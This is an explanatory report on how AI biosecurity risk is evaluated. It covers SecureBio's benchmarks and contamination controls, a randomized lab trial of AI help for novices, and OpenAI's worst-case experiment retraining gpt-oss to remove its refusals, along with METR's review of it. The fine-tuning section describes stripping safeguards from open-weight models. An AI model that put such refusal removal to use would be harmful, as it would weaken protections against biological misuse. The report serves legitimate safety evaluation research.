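A full set of worked answers to troubleshooting questions could help someone trying to grow a dangerous virus. Publishing the tests would also lead to contamination, where test material ends up in models' training data. SecureBio forbids developers to train on its tests and marks the files with canary strings, unusual sequences of characters that make a leak easier to spot. It also keeps some questions from everyone outside the organisation and regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on the rest. If a model does much better on the questions that others have seen, it has probably memorised some of them.

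When SecureBio runs private tests for a developer, it withholds the solutions and reports only summary scores, so the developer can't tell which questions its model got wrong. This also prevents outside readers from finding flawed questions or answers that specialists would dispute.

A high score on unseen questions is still good evidence that a model knows a great deal of practical virology. If nothing has leaked, a model can't reach 52% under all-or-nothing marking by guessing, and it can't do so if the answer key is mostly wrong. The score is much weaker evidence about danger, and Mueller and Donoughe themselves call the link between benchmark scores and real-world risk an open question. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a preprint that is mostly about the gap between the two.

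### Scores that changed between reports

OpenAI and SecureBio came closest to a rerun with GPT-5.6 Sol, when both reported a score on the virology test. OpenAI got 55.5% and SecureBio's best configuration got 53.5%. Scores this close make a serious error by either side unlikely. The two may have used slightly different question sets, because OpenAI's card described 350 questions and SecureBio had counted 322 in April. By September, OpenAI's card also gave the number as 322.

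Other scores moved more. SecureBio gave GPT-5.5 53.2% on World Class Bio in April, but the GPT-5.6 card lists GPT-5.5 at 59.7%. Refusals can't explain the whole rise, because GPT-5.5 refused only 4.9% of the questions, and leaving those out would raise the April score to about 56%. SecureBio had planned to test the released version, which may have been better than the checkpoint it tested in April. The marking may also have changed, since the test has open-ended answers. For that alone to explain the rise, about one in seven of the answers originally marked wrong would have to be marked right.

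Reported scores vary more on ReproBAIT, a test in which a model must rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers that describe them. SecureBio's summary of the GPT-5.6 Sol tests reports that the model recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on average. In OpenAI's September card, which compares the model with Astra on six tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 69% and a helpful-only version of Astra scores 83%. The most likely reason for GPT-5.6 Sol's two different scores is a different selection of tasks. Comparing Astra's 83% with the earlier 82% would therefore misleadingly suggest almost no progress.

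The tools around the model, in contrast, made little difference to the knowledge tests. Without OpenAI's Codex harness, GPT-5.6 Sol still scored about 54% on virology and 68% on World Class Bio, according to SecureBio. SecureBio also reported that, with its safeguards in place after the limited release, the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%.

SecureBio has since assessed GPT-6.2 Astra under several safeguard settings, which showed how completely refusals can hide a capability. Astra set new records in virology but did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on World Class Bio. It also scored 57.7% on a second version of the virology test, almost the same as on the first. If the second version contains new questions, the similar scores are a good sign that Astra had not just memorised the old ones.

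### The small number of experts

OpenAI's cards show how few people stand behind the human side of these comparisons.

| What the experts did | Number of experts |
|---|---|
| Took the Virology Capabilities Test | 36 |
| Took the 108-question test on published laboratory protocols | 19 |
| Took TroubleshootingBench, 156 questions on unpublished procedures | 12 |
| Answered a survey used to set thresholds for two protein and DNA design tests | 20 |
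| Answered a survey used to set thresholds for three newer tests | 14 |

Even if nobody served twice, that is only 101 people. The number of people who wrote the questions is a separate figure and is harder to establish. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote out 52 procedures they had used in their own laboratories, then devised three realistic mistakes for each. Other experts then reviewed the questions. This work is slow, and OpenAI is already considering retiring the test because models may be close to the highest score it can usefully measure.

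Evaluating better models also requires rarer experts. World Class Bio tests knowledge that only a few specialists have, yet GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every expert who took it. An evaluator who wants a harder test must find someone who knows more than those experts, or several people who can check an answer together.

The thresholds for concern also depend on small groups of experts. In April, OpenAI proposed thresholds of 50% on a protein-design test and 80% on a DNA-design test. By June, it was using 30% and 90%, citing its own specialists and the survey of 20 outside experts. No model came near either pair of thresholds, so no safety decision changed, but the 20-point shift on the protein-design test could have decided the outcome for a more capable model.

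Paying assessors might attract more specialists. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that OpenAI offers all outside assessors money or free use of its models, though some decline, and that payment never depends on the result. It gives no rates, so a reader can't judge whether the pay would attract an experienced virologist. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and does other assessments without funding.

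Different tests also require different kinds of access. A virologist can answer most knowledge questions without a security clearance or a laboratory. Judging whether advice would work with a dangerous pathogen is harder, and SecureBio's team for GPT-5.5 included people who had developed disease models for high-containment laboratories. Some government tests use scenarios relevant to national security, and CAISI's agreements with developers allow for classified work. Few academic biologists are likely to have both the right laboratory experience and a clearance.

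#### The same people in several roles

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares reports on three models, lists biology tests from SecureBio, the consultancy Deloitte and the AI company Faculty. A version of SecureBio's virology test appears in all three reports. Not every developer has a specialist biology evaluator. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a large open-weight model, has separate sections on outside tests by the security firms Gray Swan and Irregular, but none on tests by a biology organisation.

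SecureBio works for both AI developers and government bodies. Mueller and Donoughe report that it licenses tests to several leading developers, recruits experts for their human baselines and assesses their models before release. It has a research contract with CAISI and is part of a contract to supply biology tests to the EU's AI Office. Two of its staff also co-wrote the STREAM reporting standard (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which lists eight authors.

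SecureBio has also given developers lists of dangerous topics to remove from training data, and several leading models incorporate this work. SecureBio may therefore be judging how well its own safeguards worked. A company and a government could also appear to confirm each other's results if both used SecureBio's questions and shared its assumptions.

This overlap is hard to avoid in such a small field, and the people who know how to filter hazardous biology are often the best qualified to test for it. SecureBio publishes its own reports and follows AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluators. Its findings on GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals suggest it is willing to embarrass a client. A second team with its own questions and experts would still provide better evidence than another score from the same test.

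### Automatic marking

Experts have to settle the answers to a multiple-choice test only once, but open-ended answers need marking after every run. Ten runs of World Class Bio produce 960 answers. An expert who spent five minutes on each would need 80 hours, or two working weeks, for one test of one model, which is more time than SecureBio had with GPT-5.5.

The usual solution is to have experts write a rubric, a list of points that an answer must or must not contain, and have an AI model grade answers against it. SecureBio does this for ABLE's planning task. This allows more answers to be graded for the same amount of expert time, but an AI judge may reward an answer that uses the right words without making practical sense, or reject a good approach that is missing from the rubric.

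SecureBio's work shows why people still need to read the answers. Astra produced the most alarming answer in the set, the first to earn full marks on both criteria of the harder screening test. SecureBio's experts then read it and raised concerns about its efficiency and reliability, so OpenAI describes its practical feasibility as uncertain.

One example can't show how often automatic marking and experts disagree. Even the average agreement rate might be high when they often disagree on difficult answers, since most answers are probably easy to mark. A similar gap appeared in Anthropic's software findings, where human reviewers agreed with most of Claude's severity ratings but with a much smaller share of its "critical" ones. It would help if biology evaluators had experts mark a random sample of answers and all the highest-scoring dangerous ones, then published the agreement rate for each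 group.

OpenAI's newest tests avoid some of the problem by using laboratory measurements as the answer key. In one, the model is given results for about half of 411 variants of a human protein and must predict the rest. No expert needs to mark the predictions, and the data were unpublished, so the model could not have memorised them. People still have to decide which score would be worrying. Astra scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60, which OpenAI set after internal discussion and the survey of 14 experts, and which it admits was difficult to choose.

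### OpenAI's expert panels

For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI also asked a panel of biology experts to judge the model directly. The experts tried their own scenarios from beginning to end on a helpful-only model, then scored how much it could help someone like themselves compared with how much it could help a novice.

A panel of experts can notice problems that a fixed test misses, such as a plausible-sounding plan that leaves out a crucial step. It also makes good use of scarce experts, because they assess the model's advice instead of writing hundreds of questions. But the scores are opinions about what someone else could do. An expert may fill a gap in the instructions without noticing, or assume that a novice would get stuck at a step that a patient novice could get past. Only a trial with novices can test those guesses. Another panel might also give different scores, and outsiders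 cannot repeat the exercise without the helpful-only model.

### The NTI working group on comparable results

In August 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, set out plans for evaluators to report their tests more consistently. NTI and Concordia AI convene the *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, which includes people from organisations in China, the European Union, Britain and the United States. SecureBio gives the group technical advice.

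The group plans to define the reporting fields an outsider would need to reproduce or validate a result. It separates the system under test from the test procedure. The description of the system should cover the underlying model, its instructions, its reasoning settings, the surrounding software and tools, and its safeguards. The description of the procedure should cover the tasks, the evaluator's access, the resources used to draw out good performance, the scoring method and the baseline.

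Those details would probably explain why GPT-5.5's World Class Bio score rose by 6.5 points between reports. They would also help with simpler comparisons. NTI points out that changing a model's reasoning effort from "max" to "high" can alter its score, yet evaluators do not always report the setting. For the virology test, the 2025 comparison of model reports found that Google gave confidence intervals for Gemini 2.5 Pro but no human baseline, while the reports on Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3 gave no confidence intervals.

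The group also plans to examine whether scores stay the same across repeated runs and different markers, which would help show how far evaluators can trust automatic marking. It warns that better reporting cannot prove that two tests measure the same ability. Two evaluators could describe their methods perfectly and still disagree about a model if one's questions test memory and the other's test practical judgement.

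The members have agreed to discuss only information that is already public, and NTI does not publish their names. These rules let evaluators from rival countries talk without exchanging hazardous material. They also prevent the group from sharing private questions, evaluation data or model access, and from testing or certifying models. An outsider could learn from the group's template exactly what a repeat of SecureBio's virology test requires, but would still have to get the questions from SecureBio and the pre-release model from its developer.

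## The randomized laboratory trial of AI help for novices

Developers treat a high score on the virology test as a warning sign because a model that can answer its questions might also help a beginner in the laboratory. But knowledge tests are becoming less informative, since all 13 models that Reflection AI compared on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test scored at least 48%, while human experts scored 31%.

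In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit then called Panoplia Laboratories, tested the inference on beginners in a real laboratory. It ran a randomized controlled trial, which assigns people to groups by chance so that a large difference in results probably comes from the thing being tested.

### Design

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. One group of 76 could use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block hazardous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI models before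 learning which group they were in.

The participants then spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in the laboratory over eight weeks. Their five tasks used low-risk materials to model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose what they needed from a list that included irrelevant items. They could try as often as they liked. The main outcome was success at all three "core" tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

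The researchers pre-registered the trial by publicly recording its main outcome before it began. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group they came from. An independent statistician assigned the groups using numbers from a public NIST random-number service, drawn at times fixed in advance, which makes the assignment hard to rig and possible to audit. The researchers lowered the passing standard for the virus task fivefold after the laboratory work had ended, and they also switched to a statistical test better suited to small numbers, but they made both changes before they knew who had used the models.

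The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, paid for part of the trial and had a seat on the advisory board that authorized publication. Staff from six AI companies also helped with the design or operations. But the funders had no authority over the design, and the pre-registration and blind judging made it hard to bias the main result in the companies' favour.

### Results

Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them. If models made no difference, the model group would still do at least this well about 76% of the time (P = 0.759). The main result is therefore not evidence that the models helped.

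Most of the individual tasks went somewhat better with models, according to Active Site.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

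The clearest gain was in growing cells, where the model group also succeeded about six days earlier. The difference in success rates just missed the usual cutoff for significance (P = 0.059). It was significant among the 128 people with good attendance (P = 0.025), but the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, so one low P value could easily be due to chance.

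Hong and colleagues also split the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the model group for 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because the same people appear in every count and nobody can reach a late step without passing the early ones. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers combined all the tasks and estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a modest hindrance to a large benefit.

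### Statistical power

Only nine people completed the core tasks, too few to reveal a moderate effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. About 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference 90% of the time. The actual base rate was 6.6%, which made the trial much less sensitive.

Suppose models doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. The number of people needed in each group to detect this is roughly

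(*a* + *b*)² × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*q* − *p*)²,

where *p* and *q* are the two success rates, *a* reflects how strict the test is about false alarms, and *b* reflects how often it should detect a real effect. The usual test looks for a difference in either direction, with a 5% false-alarm rate, so *a* is 1.96. For an 80% chance of detection, *b* is 0.84. The answer is about 320 people per group, four times the trial's size. The researchers' own test looked only for an improvement, which lowers *a* to 1.64 and the answer to about 250.

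Hong and colleagues estimated that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Five people in the internet group succeeded, so 13 people in the model group (17%) would have had to succeed for the difference to be statistically significant.

The trial rules out a very large effect. Four of 77 people succeeded with these models, so the true success rate was probably between 2% and 13%, far below the 40.4% the researchers had planned for. But the 95% interval for the ratio between the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have doubled the success rate or halved it. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't show that the models had no effect, and a doubling would matter if many people were trying to make a weapon.

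The main result also depended on a few able people. Participants could attempt the virus task only after passing the cell task. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success with the virus, fewer than two people in the internet group would have completed all three tasks, but five did. Assigning one or two such people to the other group could have changed which group did better.

The trial also does not show how many novices could build a dangerous virus. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to buy materials or join the tasks into one continuous project, all of which made success easier. On the other hand, they had only eight weeks and could not ask anyone for help.

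### What forecasters expected

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results before they were known. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks. Four people in the model group did, compared with the roughly 21 implied by the forecast.

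The 17 virologists were furthest off, with median forecasts of 30% success for the control group and 40% for the model group. The 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest with 8% and 16%, but they still expected models to double the success rate. The trial was too small to show whether they were wrong about the doubling, although their 16% for the model group was probably too high.

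The result changed opinions about the danger only slightly. Among the 65 people who answered a second survey, the median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected a similar result if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models. Their median forecast for the model group was 7%.

### Errors in the models' advice

One explanation for the result is that novices lacked the tacit knowledge of experienced scientists. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text can only describe.

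But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the models' advice was often wrong. They and other researchers from SecureBio and the think tank RAND had examined the participants' chats and notebooks. In their last attempt at the DNA task, 27 of the 60 people in the model group used the wrong pieces of DNA and another four used the wrong method. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 as choosing the right materials, and because only 12 went on to succeed, poor laboratory skills seemed to be the problem. But many of the 56 had requested several options, only some of which were right.

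That leaves 29 people with a workable plan, of whom 12 (41%) succeeded. If all 60 had chosen a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have passed, twice the actual number. This estimate is probably too high, because those who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. This is a good reason to expect more help from newer models, but beginners still have to be able to use the better advice in the lab. The reanalysis is also not fully independent, since staff from SecureBio and RAND had helped with the trial.

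*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), by SecureBio scientists, argues that people put too much faith in inexperience as a safeguard. It estimates that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. The trial partly supports this argument. More than half of the internet group learned to grow human cells, which the researchers had expected to be harder. But in both groups, fewer than one in five people completed each of the other two core tasks.

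### The Scale AI and SecureBio study

Models helped novices much more in a computer-based study that the data company Scale AI ran with SecureBio. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 57 participants worked on eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and about 17% with models. On the virology test, novices with models scored 27.7%, novices without them 5.1%, and experts 22.2%.

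Novices with models were about 3.4 times as accurate as those without, a large effect. The study's best-known figure, 4.16, is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones). The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) treats it as a ratio of accuracies when it says models made novices "4.16 times more accurate".

The main reason the two studies differ is probably that a novice at a computer can pass on a model's answer without understanding it. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that the novices added little. In a laboratory, the novice also has to carry out the advice, recognise when something has gone wrong and describe the problem well enough to get useful help.

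Models may also add less when good instructions are easy to find. In one of the computer tasks, Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key scientific paper, and novices with models scored 53%, while those without scored 58%. Missing instructions and refusals by some models make that result less reliable, but it is consistent with the laboratory trial, where the internet group could look up videos and published methods.

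The participants differed too. Only ten people did all the written tests, alternating between working with and without models, and some participants in the study had experience writing prompts or testing models. The 77 people in Active Site's model group had four hours of training, and 40% of them never uploaded an image. It is unclear how much more practice would have helped, since those who used the models more did not succeed more often at growing cells.

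### The Los Alamos pilot

An earlier study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States was too small to settle the matter. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees without laboratory experience to make harmless bacteria produce a protein. Three of the five who could use OpenAI's o1 model as well as the internet succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. Even if the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would appear about a quarter of the time.

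With a second attempt, the model group's total rose to four. Romero-Severson and colleagues give the internet group's total as three, but the successes they describe add up to two. Staff also helped people who got stuck, so neither total measures what novices can do alone.

The pilot is more useful for designing other trials. An earlier version of ChatGPT that could handle video and audio kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none, an error that a written test would probably miss. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, so that any benefit from AI is easy to detect. Active Site's core workflow came close to that standard, but almost nobody could complete it with AI either. Both teams suggest tracking each step, which gives useful data even when few people finish.

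### Developers' own trials

Developers also run uplift trials, but they mostly ask participants to write plans rather than do laboratory work. Zhang and colleagues write that Anthropic found notable uplift in its trials on acquiring biological weapons, and that this finding contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. They add that some earlier uplift studies had only 8 to 10 participants.

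Some later trials have found that models also help experts. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview reports average scores of 0.64 for biologists with AI help and 0.37 for those with only the internet, though none of the plans was fully workable. In OpenAI's 2024 trial with GPT-4, 50 experts and 50 students did slightly better with the model, but the difference was not statistically significant.

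Outsiders can see the size of the effect from such figures, but not the plans the graders scored. A detailed plan for a biological attack is an information hazard, and so is a marking scheme that explains how to improve one. Readers therefore cannot check whether the graders rewarded plans that would work or plans that only sounded expert. Active Site avoided much of this problem by using harmless stand-ins and measuring physical results.

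### Cost and delay

The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to a METR post by one of its organisers. The organiser puts the cost of SecureBio's virology test at about $0.4 million and that of LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, at $2.9 million, and argues that the main obstacle to more trials is a shortage of people who can run them well. At the same average cost per person, a trial with 500 to 640 people, enough to detect a doubling, would cost $6 million to $8 million, but the actual cost would probably be lower because much of it is fixed.

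The participants began in June 2025 with models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. They got access to GPT-5 in August, about two weeks before the trial ended. The paper came out on 18 February 2026, almost six months after the laboratory work finished. OpenAI alone has since released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the trial provides little direct evidence about the models people use now.

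Developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so they can't run an eight-week trial before each release. The METR post proposes running trials every six months, possibly with pooled money from AI companies, and using the results to check whether the faster tests still predict anything useful. Another option is to keep recruiting new participants as new models come out. A permanent team could reuse the tasks, approvals and analysis code, and might then publish the main result within weeks of the last session.

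This schedule works only if a developer can tighten its safeguards after a bad result, so it would not work for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies. The post also urges companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since safeguards can take months to develop. It calls for pilot trials with experts, who are harder to recruit and whose success at new research is harder to measure.

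### Repeating the trial with newer models

Another team could repeat most of the trial from what is public. Hong and colleagues published the pre-registration, the analysis plan, the code, the criteria for success and the rules for internet and model access. Their data statement does not mention the chat transcripts, although SecureBio and RAND were able to study them. The transcripts revealed mistakes by the models that the success rates could not show.

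A new team would need a suitable laboratory, ethical approval and, most importantly, models without their usual biology filters. For the leading commercial models, that requires the developers' cooperation. An exact repeat may be impossible if the 2025 models are no longer available, and today's novices have had another year of practice with chatbots. A test of newer models would therefore need its own internet-only group instead of reusing the 6.6% figure from 2025.

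Active Site has said it is committed to repeating the trial, but no laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models appears to have been published by early December. The tests Turner quotes from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 system card examine the model without a human partner. One of them, by Sequitur Research, measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra can complete by itself. A model that does well on it may know what to do at each stage, but the simulation doesn't test whether a novice could carry out the steps.

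## OpenAI's gpt-oss: outside review of an experiment few could repeat

Repeating the novice trial with an unfiltered commercial model would require the developer's help. But anyone, including attackers, can download an open-weight model and train it to stop refusing. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights therefore has to consider what the model could do after someone has altered it.

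OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model stayed below the company's "High" level in biology and cybersecurity even after OpenAI retrained it for harm. A model counts as High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

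Developers of open-weight models had usually reported much less. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a comparison published three weeks earlier, found that Meta had made only a vague statement about chemical and biological danger for Llama 3.1, and that DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluation for R1.

### The worst-case experiment

OpenAI describes the experiment in a separate paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). The researchers point out that developers of earlier open-weight models mostly reported how often the model refused unsafe requests. Those figures describe the released version, and a determined attacker can remove the refusals with further training. The researchers therefore acted as the attacker, training gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing and trying to make it as capable as possible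 in biology and cybersecurity.

OpenAI's hypothetical attacker has skilled staff, specialist data and millions of dollars for computing, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. That budget is generous, given that the original training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost about $4 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Few universities or non-profits could afford a similar experiment, and they would also lack OpenAI's internal training software and some of its biology data. OpenAI published only an outline of the method and did not release the retrained models.

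The researchers mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already rated below High. They also compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Tests | Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Retrained gpt-oss compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point better on one test, worse on three | Clearly better on one test, about level with at least one rival on the others |
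| SecureBio's four biology tests | Similar on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Cybersecurity | Three points worse on professional-level flag tasks; neither solved a cyber range unaided | Not compared |

OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities of open models but would not significantly advance them. It had not retrained the rival models, so their worst-case scores could be higher than the ones it reported. This strengthens the conclusion, because gpt-oss's real lead may be smaller than the reported one.

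The cybersecurity result is harder to interpret. Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple tools and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the professional-level capture-the-flag tasks. They considered that many attempts feasible for someone searching open-source code in private, but a deterrent for someone trying to stay hidden on a live system. Mythos Preview later found the OpenBSD flaw by searching in private, in a thousand runs. The paper and the model card also conflict on whether any model solved a cyber range when given hints.

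### What the reviewers saw and recommended

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method before the release. METR (2025) published its own account on 23 October, 11 weeks after the weights came out.

The reviewers received an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and transcripts of test runs, and then questioned the researchers for an hour. The results they saw at this stage came from a different OpenAI model, o4-mini. OpenAI then ran the gpt-oss experiments, taking the reviewers' advice into account, and METR read the published paper. METR could therefore improve the design of the experiment, but it does not mention seeing any transcripts from gpt-oss.

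OpenAI also limited what the reviewers could recommend. Suggestions had to be about better elicitation or additional tests, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and be achievable within 14 working days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI did not ask METR to consider actors with more resources than the imaginary attacker, such as a biology start-up that might retrain the model extensively and publish the result for others to build on.

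OpenAI says the reviewers made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent. METR says it made 17 of the recommendations, six of them urgent. Subtracting METR's figures from OpenAI's would leave the other two reviewers with five recommendations in total but six urgent ones. That is impossible, so OpenAI probably merged some recommendations that overlapped.

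METR paid particular attention to ProtocolQA, a test of finding mistakes in published laboratory procedures. On OpenAI's other three biology tests, o3 had already beaten the expert baselines, so its rating below High seemed to depend on this one. The review led to several changes:

- OpenAI fixed problems in an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had made models look better than they were, and reran all the models.
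- It trained gpt-oss on material closer to ProtocolQA, in case the low score reflected a lack of practice.
- It added TroubleshootingBench, which uses unpublished procedures.
- It switched to the final version of SecureBio's virology test and reported refusals separately from wrong answers.

Correcting ProtocolQA lowered the models' scores, while the extra training could have raised them, so not all of the advice favoured the answer OpenAI wanted. Even after that training, gpt-oss scored below the median expert's 42% on ProtocolQA. It also scored below the 36.4% threshold on TroubleshootingBench, as did o3.

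OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations. One was to let the model choose the best of several attempts on every test. OpenAI had tried this on some tests and expected little further gain. Another was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI replied that the test provided a unique safety signal. Dropping it would also have removed the only original biology test on which o3 fell short of the experts.

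The third was to estimate how much an open model could add by answering questions that closed models refuse. OpenAI said this would reveal little, because closed models rarely refused its mostly harmless test questions. That is true of the tests, but an attacker's real requests would not be harmless.

METR was least satisfied with OpenAI's answer about the threshold for rating a model High. It had asked for clear criteria, such as which expert baselines the model would have to beat. OpenAI first described a "holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders therefore could not check its claim that a model was below the threshold.

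METR originally mentioned differences between the draft and the published paper when it discussed this request. OpenAI, which had to approve METR's post under a nondisclosure agreement, asked METR to remove this because drafts are confidential. METR says the edit did not change its conclusions, but readers can't tell how the published paper differed from the draft.

### Whether review was the right substitute

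OpenAI argues that outside review suited this experiment better than independent replication. The experiment needed infrastructure and expertise that are rare outside the major AI companies, so outsiders working alone would probably have learned little about the worst case.

This is a good argument about the training. A team with weaker tools would probably have produced a less capable model, whose low scores would have seemed to confirm OpenAI's claim but provided almost no evidence for it. Reviewers who know where to look can do more by pointing out that the original attempt was too weak.

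But testing a retrained model is much easier than making one. For biology, OpenAI trained the worst-case version itself and let an outside group, SecureBio, run its own knowledge tests, longer design tasks and manual probing. According to OpenAI, SecureBio found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better than an unmodified DeepSeek R1-0528 but was less reliable and thorough than o3. OpenAI reports no similar outside test of the cybersecurity version.

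Reviewers also see only what the developer shows them. If OpenAI had left out a training run that produced a much stronger model, METR would have had no way to know, though there is no sign that this happened. Even an honest developer can fail to test for something. OpenAI's cybersecurity tests used capture-the-flag tasks and simulated networks, so they did not measure whether gpt-oss could find unknown flaws in real software.

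*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* has since also passed peer review at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Conference reviewers judge a paper's reasoning and reported evidence, but they do not normally spend millions of dollars repeating an experiment.

### Independent tests after the release

Publishing the weights removed one of the biggest obstacles to independent testing. Outsiders no longer needed OpenAI's permission to test the model. A model offered through a commercial service can change, but a downloaded copy of gpt-oss will behave in 2030 as it did in 2025, apart from random variation and differences in the software that runs it.

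No outside team appears to have published a replication of the worst-case experiment. Independent researchers have mostly tested the released model, and those tests provide only indirect evidence about a retrained one.

The most relevant figures come from CAISI, which included gpt-oss in its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model. Cybench is a set of capture-the-flag tasks, and CVE-Bench tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in web applications.

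| Model | Cybench | CVE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (closed) | 73.5 | 65.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 (closed) | 46.9 | 66.7 |
| gpt-oss | 49.5 | 42.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 40.0 | 50.5 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 35.5 | 36.0 |

Gpt-oss scored well below GPT-5 on both Cybench and CVE-Bench, which fits OpenAI's claim that it was not exceptionally dangerous. But it beat the open model DeepSeek R1-0528 by 14 points on Cybench and 6 on CVE-Bench. OpenAI's assurance that the release did not significantly advance open models covered only biology, and these scores suggest that it may have been a larger step in cybersecurity.

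The attempts to repeat the Mythos examples tested whether models could find flaws in real software, which OpenAI had not tested. With AISLE's scanner, the smaller gpt-oss model could often find the FreeBSD flaw in a whole file. The weights had not changed since August 2025, but people had since built better harnesses for them, which no developer could have included in an earlier worst-case test.

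Other work is less relevant to OpenAI's claim. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists a capability evaluation of gpt-oss-120b, but METR's usual time-horizon tests do not measure whether a model can help with a biological weapon. On *BioTIER* (2026), a test of how well models refuse risky biology requests, gpt-oss-120b scored 47.1%, the best of the open-weight models but far below GPT-5's 73.4%. This confirms that its refusals offer limited protection, as OpenAI had assumed in its experiment.

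Overall, the later evidence is compatible with OpenAI's claim but does not test it directly. For biology, the best outside evidence about the retrained model is still the work SecureBio did before the release.

Newer open-weight models have also made the comparison with 2025 rivals less reassuring. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that every model it tested, including the open-weight Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5, beat the median human on three biology tasks. Those two models rarely refused. Wallace and colleagues had warned that a series of releases could together reach a dangerous level even if each one looked like a small step.

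### The large open-weight releases of 2026

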